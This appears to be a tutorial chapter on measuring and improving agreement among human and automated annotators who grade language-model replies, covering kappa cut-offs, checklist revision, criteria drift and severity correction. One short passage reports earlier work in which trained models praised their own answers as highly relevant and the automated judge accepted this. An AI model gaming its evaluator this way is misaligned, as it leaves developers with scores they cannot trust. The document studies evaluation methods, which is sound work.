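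*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, made a similar comparison with three automated judges. The judges' alpha was as low as 0.42 on one measure, and their rank correlations were nearly the same as their alpha. The correlations would have been much higher than alpha if the judges had differed only in severity, as Ana and Ben do, so the judges must have disagreed about which outputs were better.

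Whether severity matters depends on what the developer does with the scores. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* gives the example of attractiveness ratings, where consistency is enough to pick out the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but choosing every face above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. Ana and Ben rank these five replies identically, but if the developer accepted only replies scoring 5 or more, Ana would pass three and Ben one. A developer also needs absolute agreement when annotators divide the outputs between them, as the two reviewers of job interviews did, because the averages then depend on which annotator scored which outputs.

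### How high is high enough?

Many papers call a kappa above 0.6 "substantial". The word comes from a scale by Landis and Koch, which *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* reproduces: 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch acknowledged that the divisions were arbitrary.

Other researchers use different cutoffs. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.67 and describes it as below the usual 0.70 threshold for substantial agreement, although it counts as substantial on Landis and Koch's scale. *RECOM* (2026) requires an alpha of at least 0.80. An intraclass correlation of 0.70 is "moderate" on the scale in *Scoring reading parameters* and "good" on the one in *Treatment and Management of Anaplastic Thyroid Carcinoma*.

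A cut-off means even less if nobody says which statistic it applies to. The plan for *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026), a study of AI-written reports on humanitarian emergencies, required agreement of at least 0.7 between automated judges and a person but didn't specify the statistic. All four judges passed on percent agreement (0.79 to 0.91), but only one passed on kappa (0.59 to 0.80).

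The treatment of ties can matter as much as the choice of statistic. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) compared 21 automated judges with people who chose the better of two responses. It reports that 85 per cent agreement on one benchmark corresponded to a kappa of about 0.48, and attributes the gap to chance agreement. But with two equally common answers, 85 per cent agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. The paper's agreement figure excludes pairs that people called ties, and if its kappa includes them, much of the gap comes from the ties.

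A deeper problem with fixed cut-offs is that consistency depends on the outputs as well as the annotators. If the noise variance is 0.5 and the outputs differ widely in quality, with a variance of 2.0, consistency is 2.0/2.5 = 0.80. If the same annotators then rate outputs from several good models, and quality has a variance of only 0.5, consistency falls to 0.5/1.0 = 0.50, even though the annotators are just as careful. The lower value is still useful because it shows that a single rating is now weak evidence of which output is better.

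A single agreement figure for a whole checklist can also hide a bad question. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine one criterion that applies to 80 per cent of items and has a kappa of 0.9, and another that applies to 5 per cent and has a kappa of 0.2. The two kappas average 0.55, but pooling all the answers into one table gives a kappa above 0.8, partly because annotators get credit for knowing that the first answer is usually yes and the second usually no. In the citation study, most disagreements were about two of the nine fields in each reference, and excluding those two raised kappa from 0.67 to 0.84. A developer who finds low overall agreement should look for the questions responsible before blaming the annotators.

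If the analyst drops every reply that either annotator marked "not applicable", kappa describes only the replies both felt able to judge. A kappa of 0.7 is therefore much weaker evidence of agreement when 40 per cent of replies were dropped than when 5 per cent were.

One alternative to a fixed cut-off is to check whether an automated judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compares its judge's kappa with the ten kappas from all pairs of five human experts. This accounts for the difficulty of the task, but the test is easy to pass when the people barely agree. It makes more sense for a developer to base the required agreement on the decision being made, because noise in each rating matters much less when averaging over a thousand outputs than when deciding whether to block one reply.

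### Agreeing on the wrong thing

Two annotators can agree perfectly and both be wrong. Suppose Ana and Ben are checking whether replies call the user's task easy, and both just look for the word "simple". They will flag "a simple syrup of sugar and water" and miss "anyone could do this", and their kappa will be 1. Discussing disagreements wouldn't reveal the mistake, because they have no disagreements to discuss. If they learned the rule in the same training round, a third annotator from that round would probably agree with them.

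Han and Kim found something similar with automated judges. They had a panel of five language models apply rubrics, identified the clauses on which the models disagreed most, and had one of the five, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite those clauses. On a collection of news summaries, alpha among the judges rose by 0.069, while rewriting the same number of other clauses did not have this effect. But the judges' correlation with human experts did not detectably change (difference −0.007, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021). The clearer wording gave the judges a common reading of the rubric, but apparently not the one the experts had. On two other collections, of medical conversations and chatbot dialogue, neither alpha nor agreement with experts met the researchers' standard for an improvement.

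A judge can also agree with itself because it is biased. Norman and colleagues had models judge the same pairs of responses repeatedly, showing each pair in both orders. One model, Qwen 3 8B, scored above 0.95 for repeatability but favoured the response in one position about 69 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected from a judge with no position bias. Two judges with the same bias would agree often and have a good kappa.

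Comparing scores with those of outside experts is a better test, but scores that match well overall can still be wrong on individual outputs. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) estimated the quality of 1,600 summaries separately from human and language-model ratings, adjusting for how severe the annotators were. When they used only expert annotators and the larger models, the two sets of estimates had a rank correlation of 0.69. They then measured how far each summary's ratings differed from those predicted by its estimated quality and the annotators' severity. On this measure the correlation between people and models was only 0.09, so the summaries that divided the experts were a poor guide to those the models rated erratically. A developer who seeks a second opinion only on outputs that people find difficult would therefore miss many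 of the automated judge's mistakes.

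## How is a checklist refined against human judgements?

If a developer finds low agreement on one question, or a fault such as "sweetie" that no question covers, they have to change the checklist and test whether the change worked. This usually takes several rounds of rating, comparing and rewriting.

### The revision loop

To test a draft of the condescension checklist, the developer picks 15 replies at random. Ana and Ben each answer all five questions about every reply without conferring, because discussion could lead them to agree even if the checklist were unclear. For each yes, they copy the words in the reply that led to it.

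The developer then lists the questions on which their answers differ and looks for the cause of each difference.

| Cause | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear wording | "Obviously, rye holds more water." Ana thinks this calls the question obvious. Ben thinks it describes only the answer. | Reword the question to say whether this counts |
| Missing rule | "Let it cool, sweetie." Ana files this under assumed inexperience because it fits nowhere else. Ben answers no. | Add a question about pet names |
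| Carelessness | Ben overlooks "It's really quite simple" at the end of a long reply. | Correct the answer and leave the checklist alone |
| Difference of opinion | "You may not know that rye needs a day to cool." Ana sees an assumption of inexperience, and Ben sees politeness. | Record both answers |

The copied words help to tell these causes apart. If Ana copied a phrase and Ben copied nothing, the developer can show Ben the reply again without revealing Ana's answer. If he changes his answer straight away, he probably missed the phrase. If both noticed it but explain the question differently, the wording is the problem. If they explain the question the same way and still disagree, rewording it is unlikely to help. The developer could impose a rule, as with "Good question", but Ana and Ben would then record the same answer while still disagreeing.

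After revising the checklist, the developer gives Ana and Ben a fresh batch of replies. It helps to fix one kind of error at a time. In *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation*, Kim, Kim and Aizawa (2026) did this with language models that marked the names of diseases and other biomedical terms in research abstracts. They compared the models' marks with those of experts, grouped the errors by type, and had a model write a new rule for the largest group. They also gave it examples that the old guidelines already handled correctly and told it not to change those results. The developer can likewise keep a few replies that Ana and Ben agreed on and check that the new wording doesn't change their answers.

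Kim and colleagues stopped revising when the match with the experts reached a preset target or when a revision brought no improvement, in which case they discarded that revision. They acknowledge that small batches make the second rule unreliable. With 15 replies, one changed answer moves percent agreement on a question by almost 7 points, so a good revision could appear not to help just by chance.

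Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, suggest continuing until clearer instructions no longer resolve disagreements. This rule suits a small project better because it depends on the reasons for the disagreements rather than a small change in a percentage. They also warn that forcing every unclear text into one category can raise agreement while making the results less valid. They suggest reporting a range instead. If 20 out of 100 replies are clearly condescending and another 10 could reasonably go either way, the rate is between 20 and 30 per cent.

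### Criteria drift

People often change their criteria once they start grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) saw this in *Who Validates the Validators?*, when they tested EvalGen, a tool that helps developers write automatic checks for a model's outputs. EvalGen suggests criteria, has the user mark some outputs as good or bad, and keeps the checks that best match those grades. Nine people who had built products with language models each used it for up to 40 minutes. Most worked on the same task, in which a model had to pick out up to three well-known people or things mentioned in a tweet and describe each in a sentence.

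Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants, for example, had required the model to pick out only proper nouns. They first marked an output as bad if it contained a single exception, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another participant had to decide whether a ban on hashtags also ruled out "Nike" when the tweet said "#Nike". "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this person said.

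Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out what their criteria are partly by grading.

Some drift is an improvement, because nobody can write a rule for a case they haven't thought of. But moving from "all" to "most" may have lowered the standard to suit the model. If the developer's product needed a list of proper nouns, the relaxed criterion would hide a fault. Writing down the reason for each change makes this easier to spot. It is reasonable to relax a criterion because users wouldn't mind, but not because the model often fails to meet it.

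Drift also means that early grades may need redoing. If Ana rated 15 replies before the checklist had a question about pet names and 15 afterwards, the two batches of grades measure slightly different things. Several EvalGen users went back and changed their earlier grades. Another user twice marked an output as bad only to be consistent with previous grades, and so applied a standard they no longer held.

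Separate yes-or-no questions reduce the work of regrading. If the developer rewords one of the five, Ana has to answer only that question again, so the first batch needs 15 new answers instead of 75. If she had given each reply a single overall rating, she would have to reconsider each reply as a whole. The developer should record which version of the checklist each answer belongs to, so that it's clear which answers to redo.

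Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if people had graded for longer, because the participants were adapting to the particular outputs in front of them, and a new model would produce different ones. Their study can't confirm this, since nobody graded for more than 40 minutes. It does give some reason to look at a good number of outputs before fixing the criteria. One participant said "you should enforce that we all look at at least 20 examples first." Even if the criteria would keep drifting, a developer who wants to compare two models has to freeze the checklist at some point and rate both with the same version.

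### Finding what a draft leaves out

Disagreements won't reveal a gap such as "sweetie" if both annotators answer no to every question. But the developer can also find missing criteria in comments that experts have already written. A reviewer may have marked up hundreds of drafts without writing down a standard. In *Feedback-to-Rubrics*, Yoshida, Kuroki and colleagues (2026) had a language model write a rubric from such comments. The model then used the rubric to predict what the reviewer would say about particular passages, compared its predictions with the actual comments, and revised the criteria over ten rounds. For reviews of research proposals, the rubric grew from five items to nine. One of the new items covered literature reviews that list papers without comparing them.

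Yoshida and colleagues tested the rubrics on new documents in nine tasks. The same model predicted the comments and scored its own predictions from 0 to 10. The average score was 2.90 without a rubric, 4.66 with the first version and 4.93 with the refined one, so most of the gain came from the first version. Seven of the tasks used synthetic comments built from existing rubrics. In the other two, which used real comments on research proposals and on essays, refinement added only about 0.2 points.

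Comparing two replies can also reveal a missing criterion. Anyone who sees "Let it cool" next to "Let it cool, sweetie" will notice the "sweetie", even if the checklist has no question about it. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, automated such comparisons while training a language model to score well on rubrics. For each prompt, a second model compared eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model in training and one from a reference or earlier version. The second model then wrote about eight new criteria for each prompt, based on differences that the rubric did not cover.

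Adding criteria during training helps because a model can learn to exploit gaps in a fixed rubric. In earlier work that Rezaei and colleagues cite, models had begun to praise their own answers as highly relevant, and the automated judge accepted the praise as accurate. Adding criteria improved results by up to 8 per cent over the original human-written rubrics alone. But no person compared the pairs, and the improvement was in the trained model's answers. The experiment therefore supports comparison as a way to find criteria, but doesn't show that people would apply the longer rubrics more consistently.

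### Sending experts to the disputed items

Experts' time is expensive, and most items in a random batch may be easy. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used disagreement among language models to choose which items experts should see. The task was to label what tutors were doing at each point in mathematics lessons, using a codebook (a written guide to a set of labels) with 29 kinds of tutoring move and a "none" option. Six models from different companies labelled 6,595 things that tutors had said. The researchers measured disagreement on each one with a quantity called normalised entropy:

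**disagreement = −Σ p log₂ p / log₂ n**

Here n is the number of models, p is the share of them that chose a given label, and the sum runs over all the labels chosen. The result is 0 if all six models choose the same label and 1 if they choose six different ones. If they split three against three, it is 1/2.58, or 0.39.

Two experts then gave feedback on the disputed cases in three ways, and a model used each kind of feedback to revise the same early codebook. The researchers tested every version by having the six models apply it to 4,032 other statements that the experts had labelled.

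| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | none | 53.1% |
| Revised by a model, then edited by the experts | 0.9 hours | 52.0% or 53.7% |
| Revised from the experts' answers to questions about the disputes | 3.0 hours | 55.2% to 60.5% |
| Revised from the experts' labels and reasons for 120 disputed statements | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
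| The experts' own final version, after six months | about 300 hours | 57.8% |

Asking experts to edit a model's draft achieved almost nothing. He and colleagues suggest that a model with no way to settle a borderline case can only guess, and the editing did not make up for that. Editing has two accuracy figures because labels the experts hadn't reviewed could either keep their early entries or take the model's new ones. The experts had no draft to defer to when they labelled disputed statements, because they saw neither the models' answers nor the label that had led the researchers to choose each statement.

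The comparison with the experts' own codebook is less impressive than it looks. The same two experts had spent six months on the project before the experiment, so a newcomer given three hours would probably not do as well. The 300 hours also cover their work on the whole project, including the test labels. The experts did not revisit agreed labels when they later changed the codebook, so some test labels may follow outdated rules, which would lower the final codebook's score. The labelling method also revised 24 codebook entries, twice as many as the experts had reviewed when editing, so the form of the feedback may not explain the whole difference.

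Models don't always disagree about the same items as people. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models and three people give yes-or-no labels to texts from 14 political science studies. They measured disagreement among the models as 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that answered yes, so the maximum is 0.5. In the seven studies where people agreed most, model disagreement averaged 0.075 for texts on which the three people were unanimous and 0.250 for texts that divided them. But Cong and colleagues found almost no relationship between human and model disagreement when people and models scored summaries. Models can also agree on a wrong answer. A developer should therefore give experts some random items as well as those the models disagree about.

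### When revision does not help

A new rule can correct one error and cause another. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 revise the guidelines for marking disease names, the first new rule reduced the most common error from seven cases in the ten abstracts used for revision to one, but it also led the model to mark phrases that the experts had left unmarked.

On 100 other abstracts, revising the guidelines improved results slightly, but much less than having guidelines at all. Kim and colleagues measured performance with F1, a score that combines the share of names the model finds with the share of its marks that are correct. GPT-5 scored 0.46 with a brief instruction, 0.73 with the original human guidelines and 0.76 with the revised ones. Across three models and three collections, revision typically added 0.01 to 0.03. The gains were statistically significant on all three collections for Gemini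 but on none for DeepSeek.

Refinement can also add inappropriate criteria. For six of their tasks, Yoshida and colleagues again had a model score the learned rubrics from 0 to 10, this time against reference rubrics. On average, refined rubrics scored 1.17 points higher than the first versions for covering the reference criteria, but 0.19 points lower for avoiding inappropriate ones. For cybersecurity, the coverage score rose by only 0.08 points, while the score for avoiding inappropriate criteria fell by 1.06.

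Longer instructions are also harder to follow. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the codebook for one of their 14 tasks with clearer definitions and explicit rules for mixed cases. Most recent models then agreed more with people, but two of the smallest, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5-7B, agreed less. A hurried annotator might have the same trouble when a checklist grows from five questions to fifteen.

Sometimes a revision lowers agreement for what may be a good reason. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) started with texts that people had rated without explaining why. For each text, they had a language model reason its way to a rating 16 times and kept the first attempt whose rating matched the human one. Another model used this inferred reasoning to write step-by-step instructions and fuller descriptions of each score level. For example, the original codebook for judging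 a story's complexity defined a 1 only as "very simple with no elaborate elements". In the new one, raters first look for characters, events and themes, then consider how well the story develops and connects them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the rewritten codebooks with four other models on held-out texts. Averaged over eight kinds of rating, the models' rank correlation with human ratings rose from 0.316 to 0.361, and agreement among the models rose from 0.580 to 0.621. For how engaging a story was, however, agreement among the models fell from 0.883 to 0.810 while their correlation with human ratings rose from 0.303 to 0.380, so a developer who looked only at agreement would have rejected the better codebook. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models shared a bias under the vague original, which the new instructions partly removed. The rise in correlation fits that explanation but doesn't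 prove it.

The inferred reasoning is still a model's guess at why people gave their ratings, and bad reasoning can produce the right rating. Zhang and colleagues also didn't test whether the new codebooks help human annotators.

### Learning or remembering?

Annotators can improve without any change to the written criteria. In a training round, they rate the same items and then discuss their differences. Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) ran a training round for *Towards Understanding and Measuring Cognitive Atrophy in LLM Behaviour*, which studies whether chatbots that offer emotional support encourage people to rely on them instead of thinking for themselves.

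The seven annotators were graduate students in clinical psychology and related programmes. They were all given the same ten turns from counselling conversations, each with a client's message and replies from five language models. For each turn, they answered 5 questions about the message and 15 about each reply, for a total of 80 answers. They did this independently, attended a workshop on their disagreements, and then did a second independent round. The researchers compared their answers with those of three experts who had written the criteria. For six of the 20 questions, a near miss counted as a match.

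Six of the seven annotators matched the experts more often in the second round, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh matched them less often and had the lowest match overall, at 69.5 per cent, and the researchers excluded this person from the main study. The other six matched the experts on 78.8 per cent of answers and one another on 75.6 per cent.

The smallest gains may be chance. Even with 800 answers in each round, the score of an annotator who had learned nothing would typically rise or fall by about 2 points. A gain of 7.8 points is less likely to be chance, but the workshop may not have caused it. The annotators may have remembered the group's decisions if the second round used the same turns, or been given easier turns if it used different ones.

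The paper's main text describes one set shared across rounds, but an appendix describes different sets. The reported total of about 6,400 judgements fits the appendix better. If seven annotators and one expert panel each scored ten turns once, with 80 answers per turn, they would produce 8 × 10 × 80 = 6,400 answers, so each round may have had only five turns.

A simple design avoids both problems. The researcher prepares two sets of items, A and B. Half of the annotators rate A before the workshop and B afterwards, and the other half do the reverse. Nobody sees the same item twice, and any difference in difficulty between the sets cancels out when the researcher averages the two groups. A third group that rates both sets without a workshop would measure how much people improve through practice alone.

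Memory also complicates the result of Nakamura and colleagues' rewritten codebook. Agreement among their three human coders, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. But the coders were the paper's three authors, who had written the new rules and were labelling the same texts a second time. The models had no memory of the first attempt, and several of them reached an alpha between 0.54 and 0.64 with the human coders under the new rules. This suggests that the wording helped, although the models' agreement with the coders could have risen partly because the coders' own labels became more consistent.

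Discussion can also create unwritten rules. If Ana and Ben agree in conversation that "as you know" is never condescending, their answers will match from then on, but a new annotator who has only the checklist won't know the rule. Nakamura and colleagues kept their coders from discussing difficult cases because the models would have had no access to whatever the coders agreed. A developer who does hold a workshop should add every decision to the checklist and then test the checklist on someone who wasn't there.

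### Dividing 60 rated replies

The replies used to revise a checklist can't also show how well it works. Suppose Ana and Ben disagree about "Obviously, rye holds more water", and the developer adds a rule that "obviously" always counts as a yes. They will now agree about that reply, but only because the developer wrote the rule to fit it. With enough rules of this kind, they could agree on every reply they had discussed and still agree no more often than before on new ones.

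A developer who can get human ratings for 60 replies could reasonably use half to revise the checklist and keep the other half for a single test.

| Replies | Purpose | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Find problems in the draft | Ana and Ben |
| 15 | Find problems in the revised version | Ana and Ben |
| 30 | Test the final version once | Ana, Ben and Chloe, who has seen only the written checklist |

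If Ana and Ben agree well on the last 30 but Chloe agrees with neither, the discussions probably did more than the checklist.

The developer should set the 30 test replies aside at random before the first round and not read them while revising. Replies that models disagree about are useful for revision, but a test made only of these would understate agreement on ordinary replies. Replies from the same conversation should stay in the same group, because a rule written for one may fit another too closely. Yoshida and colleagues likewise kept all the comments on a document together when they divided their data.

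They used 60 per cent of the documents for learning, 20 per cent for choosing the best version and 20 per cent for testing. That split works for a large collection, but 60 replies would leave only 12 for testing. If two annotators agreed on 10 of those 12, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their agreement would be about 55 to 95 per cent. If they agreed on 24 of 30, it would be about 63 to 90 per cent.

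Even 30 replies are too few to detect a modest improvement. If Ana and Ben agree on 11 of the first 15 replies (73 per cent) and 24 of the last 30 (80 per cent), the standard error of the 7-point difference is about 14 points. The test can reveal that a checklist still works badly, but it can't show that the last revision improved agreement. If the developer reads the test disagreements and revises the checklist again, those 30 replies become revision items, and the next test needs new ones.

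## How is an annotator's severity estimated and removed?

Even with a revised checklist, annotators differ in strictness, so an analyst may still need to estimate each annotator's severity from shared items and remove it from the rest of their scores.

### Averaging the differences

The simplest method compares an annotator's scores with reference ratings for the same outputs:

**severity = average of (reference rating − annotator's score)**

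**corrected score = annotator's score + severity**

Suppose an expert rates four replies 6, 4, 5 and 3 for helpfulness, and Ben rates them 4, 3, 4 and 1. The differences are 2, 1, 1 and 2, so his severity is their average, 1.5. If he later gives a 3 to a reply that nobody else rates, adding 1.5 gives a corrected score of 4.5.

All of Ben's scores rise by the same 1.5, so the correction fixes his average but not his mistakes on particular replies. It can also push a score off the scale, turning a 6 into a 7.5 when the maximum is 7. An analyst who plans to average the scores should keep the 7.5, because cutting it to 7 would put part of the bias back.

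Many projects have no expert, so they use the average of the annotators as the reference. For Ben, that average should exclude his own scores. If Ana and Chloe both average 5 on the shared replies and Ben averages 3, he is 2 points below the others. The average of all three is 4.33, which is only 1.33 above his, because it includes his low scores. With k annotators, including his scores shrinks the gap to (k − 1)/k of its real size. It also makes him look more reliable than he is. If three people scored completely at random, each person's scores would still have a correlation of about 0.58 with the average of all three.

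Comparing each annotator with the average of the others causes a different problem if the analyst corrects everyone at once. Ana and Chloe each average 5 and Ben averages 3, so Ana and Chloe are each 1 point above the average of the other two annotators, and Ben is 2 points below. Adding 2 to Ben's scores and subtracting 1 from Ana's and Chloe's gives Ben an average of 5 and the other two an average of 4, so Ben now looks lenient. The analyst can avoid this by correcting only Ben, or by multiplying all three adjustments by (k − 1)/k, where k is the number of annotators, which brings everyone to 4.33.

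### When nobody rates everything

Annotators often share only some of their items, and each pair may share different ones. Here each reply has two scores.

| Reply | Ana | Ben | Chloe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 | – |
| 2 | 4 | – | 2 |
| 3 | – | 4 | 6 |
| Average | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

Chloe has the lowest average score, but she may have rated worse replies. To find out, the analyst has to estimate the quality of each reply, and that estimate depends on how severe its annotators were. The additive model, in which a score is quality minus severity plus noise, lets the analyst estimate quality and severity together.

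Call the three severities a, b and c, and let them add up to zero, so that each is relative to the group average. The best estimate of a reply's quality is the average of its corrected scores, which is (6 + a + 5 + b)/2 for reply 1 and (4 + a + 2 + c)/2 for reply 2. Ana's severity is the average quality of her two replies minus her average score:

**a = (17 + 2a + b + c)/4 − 5**

Because a + b + c = 0, the term 2a + b + c equals a. The equation becomes a = (17 + a)/4 − 5, so a = −1. The same steps give b = 1 and c = 0, so Ben, not Chloe, is the strictest of the three. The replies' estimated qualities are 5.5, 2.5 and 5.5. Ben's severity was hidden because he rated the two best replies.

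This is the least-squares solution, which minimizes the sum of the squared differences between actual and predicted scores. Each score here is half a point away from its prediction, and that difference is the residual noise. Six scores are far too few for a trustworthy estimate, but the same method works for a table with thousands of missing scores.

### Centring, z-scores and fitted lines

Three common corrections need only simple arithmetic.

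| Correction | Formula | What it adjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Centring | score − annotator's mean | Severity |
| z-score | (score − annotator's mean) / annotator's standard deviation | Severity and spread |
| Fitted line | intercept + slope × score | Severity and spread, to match reference ratings |

Centring does not correct centrality, but fitting a line can. For the annotator who gave a 3, a 4 and a 5 to outputs that deserved a 2, a 4 and a 6, the fitted line has a slope of 2 and an intercept of −4, which restores the right scores. The slope of 2 also doubles any noise in the annotator's other scores.

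Noise affects the slope too. Suppose an annotator uses the whole scale properly, but the noise in their scores has the same variance as the quality of the outputs. A line that predicts the reference ratings from those scores will have a slope of about 0.5. The line gives good guesses about single outputs, because an extreme score from a noisy annotator is probably too extreme. But using it to compare two models would halve the measured difference between them, so a plain offset is safer for comparisons unless the annotator's centrality is obvious.

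z-scores have a more serious weakness. Suppose Ana and Ben are equally strict, but Ana rates three replies from a good model (5, 6 and 7) and Ben rates three from a poor one (2, 3 and 4). Subtracting each person's own mean and dividing by their own standard deviation gives −1.22, 0 and 1.22 for both. The three-point difference between the models has vanished, because the calculation treated it as a difference between Ana and Ben. Centring on each person's own mean has the same flaw.

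If Ana and Ben have both rated a shared calibration set, the analyst can use each annotator's mean and standard deviation on that set instead. Suppose both have a mean of 4.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. Ana's scores become 0.33, 1 and 1.67, and Ben's become −1.67, −1 and −0.33. The good model stays two standard deviations ahead.

Knowles and Lo (2024) recommend this in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*. They studied scores from the 2022 Conference on Machine Translation, which compares translation systems every year. For each of six language pairs, between 8 and 17 annotators scored the same set of up to 100 translated segments on a slider from 0 to 100, in addition to their other work. The organisers have sometimes calculated z-scores separately for each batch of work, so two translations that an annotator scored the same could get different z-scores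 because one batch was better than the other. In the worst cases, the rank correlation between an annotator's original scores and their batch z-scores was only 0.76, whereas it would be 1 if the z-scores used a fixed mean and standard deviation for each annotator.

The calibration sets also showed differences between annotators that z-scores cannot remove. One English–Japanese annotator never gave a score below 52. Another gave 98 of 100 scores in three narrow clusters, near 33, 67 and 100, which matched labelled marks on the slider. A z-score adjusts the mean and spread but leaves such clusters in place. The median rank correlation between pairs of English–Japanese annotators was only 0.25, so they disagreed more about which translations were better than about how generously to score them.

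The share of an annotator's work taken up by a calibration set depends on how much they score afterwards. The median English–Chinese annotator in Knowles and Lo's data scored another 3,600 segments, so 100 shared ones were under 3 per cent of the work. The median English–Japanese annotator scored only 800 besides the shared ones, so the share was 11 per cent.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The additive model treats scores as ordinary numbers, so a point of severity costs a nearly perfect reply as much as an average one. But scores cannot go above the top of the scale, and even a strict annotator may give an outstanding reply full marks. The many-facet Rasch model allows for this by estimating the probability of each score level. Georg Rasch, a Danish mathematician, published the original model for test questions in 1960, and John Michael Linacre added annotators to it in the late 1980s.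 For one output, one criterion and one annotator:

**log(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τ(k)**

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| P(k) | Probability that the annotator chooses level k |
| P(k − 1) | Probability that the annotator chooses the level just below |
| θ | Quality of the output |
| δ | Difficulty of the criterion, which is higher if outputs rarely score well on it |
| α | Severity of the annotator |
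| τ(k) | Threshold for level k, or how hard it is to reach from the level below |

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of choosing level k over the level below it. Every term on the right is in the same unit, the logit. One extra logit of severity divides those odds by e (about 2.72).

For example, a scale might have levels 0, 1 and 2 and thresholds of −1 and 1. If the output has a quality of 1, and the criterion's difficulty and the annotator's severity are both 0, the log-odds are 1 − (−1) = 2 for level 1 over level 0, and 1 − 1 = 0 for level 2 over level 1. The three levels therefore have relative weights of 1, e² = 7.39 and 7.39, which add up to 15.78. The probability of the top score is 7.39/15.78, or 47 per cent.

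If severity rises to 1, both log-odds fall by 1, to 1 and −1. The weights become 1, 2.72 and 1, and the probability of the top score drops to 1/4.72, or 21 per cent. The annotator's average score falls from 1.40 to 1.00. For an excellent output with a quality of 4, the same change lowers the average only from 1.95 to 1.88. An additive correction would change both averages by the same amount.

The thresholds should rise from one level to the next, so they can also be used to check the scale. If the threshold for level 2 were lower than the one for level 1, level 1 would never be the most likely choice for any output, and the rubric might be better without that level. Sachdeva and Boudol found thresholds out of order when nine language models answered five-level questions on whether comments were dehumanising, violent or genocidal. The models still agreed fairly well about violence (Krippendorff's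 alpha of 0.758), so measuring agreement alone would not have revealed the problem.

Fit statistics measure how well each annotator's scores match the model's predictions. A common one, the mean square, compares the squared errors with the amount of randomness the model predicts. A value near 1 is normal. A much higher value means the scores are erratic, perhaps because the annotator is clicking at random. A much lower value means they are too predictable, perhaps because the annotator nearly always picks the same level. In either case, the estimated severity poorly describes how that person scores.

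Linacre's Facets software estimates everything from the scores that exist and does not need to fill in missing ones, according to its help page, Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*.

These advantages depend on strong assumptions. All the criteria must reflect a single underlying quality, and each annotator must be equally severe on all of them. The basic version also assumes that all annotators share the same thresholds, so it doesn't fit someone who avoids the ends of the scale. An analyst can estimate a separate severity for each annotator on each criterion, but this takes more data.

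When data don't fit a model, statisticians normally look for a better model, but Rasch analysts question the data. Winsteps describes data that don't fit as giving a distorted picture of the quality being measured. This approach is useful when the misfit points to a badly worded criterion. It is riskier when an analyst removes annotators to improve the fit, because some of them may have had a different but reasonable view of what makes an output good.

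### Counting the same output many times

A standard Rasch analysis also treats every rating as independent evidence, given the parameters in the equation. In *The Hierarchical Rater Model for Rated Test Items* (2002), Patz, Junker and colleagues object that this makes the results look too precise. As more people mark one student's exam, the estimated uncertainty about the student's ability shrinks towards zero, even though the student hasn't answered any more questions.

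The same can happen with AI models. Suppose a developer wants to know how helpful a model's replies are in general and collects J of them, each rated by R annotators. Ignoring severity, the error in the model's average has two parts:

**error variance = variance between replies / J + noise variance / (J × R)**

If both variances are 1, ten replies rated by one annotator give an error variance of 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 and a standard error of 0.45. With ten annotators, the error variance is 0.1 + 0.01 = 0.11 and the standard error is 0.33. Adding more annotators can't bring the standard error below 0.32, because the ten replies may have been unusually good or bad. Treating the 100 ratings as independent would give a standard error of √(2/100), or 0.14, which is less than half the correct 0.33.

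Patz and colleagues solve this with two stages. In the first, each response has an ideal rating, the score that an unbiased and perfectly reliable annotator would give it. In the second, the ideal rating determines how likely each annotator is to give each score. If the ideal rating is 4, a strict annotator might give a 3 most of the time. The gap between an annotator's most likely score and the ideal rating measures their severity, and the spread of their scores around the most likely one measures their unreliability. Extra annotators make the ideal ratings more certain but add no new responses, so the uncertainty stays realistic.

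The objection matters most when the analyst measures a model from a few outputs that each have many ratings. If each of a thousand outputs has one rating on one criterion, no output is counted twice.

### Yes-or-no criteria

Adding a constant makes little sense when the only answers are yes and no. A single severity can also hide most of an annotator's errors. Suppose 20 out of 100 replies actually call the user's task easy.

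| Annotator | Correct yes answers (out of 20) | False yes answers (out of 80) | Total yes answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Ben | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Chloe | 16 | 8 | 24 |

Ana and Ben flag the same number of replies, so they are equally strict by that measure, but most of Ben's flags are wrong. We need two error rates to describe him, the share of real cases he misses (60 per cent) and the share of other replies he wrongly flags (15 per cent).

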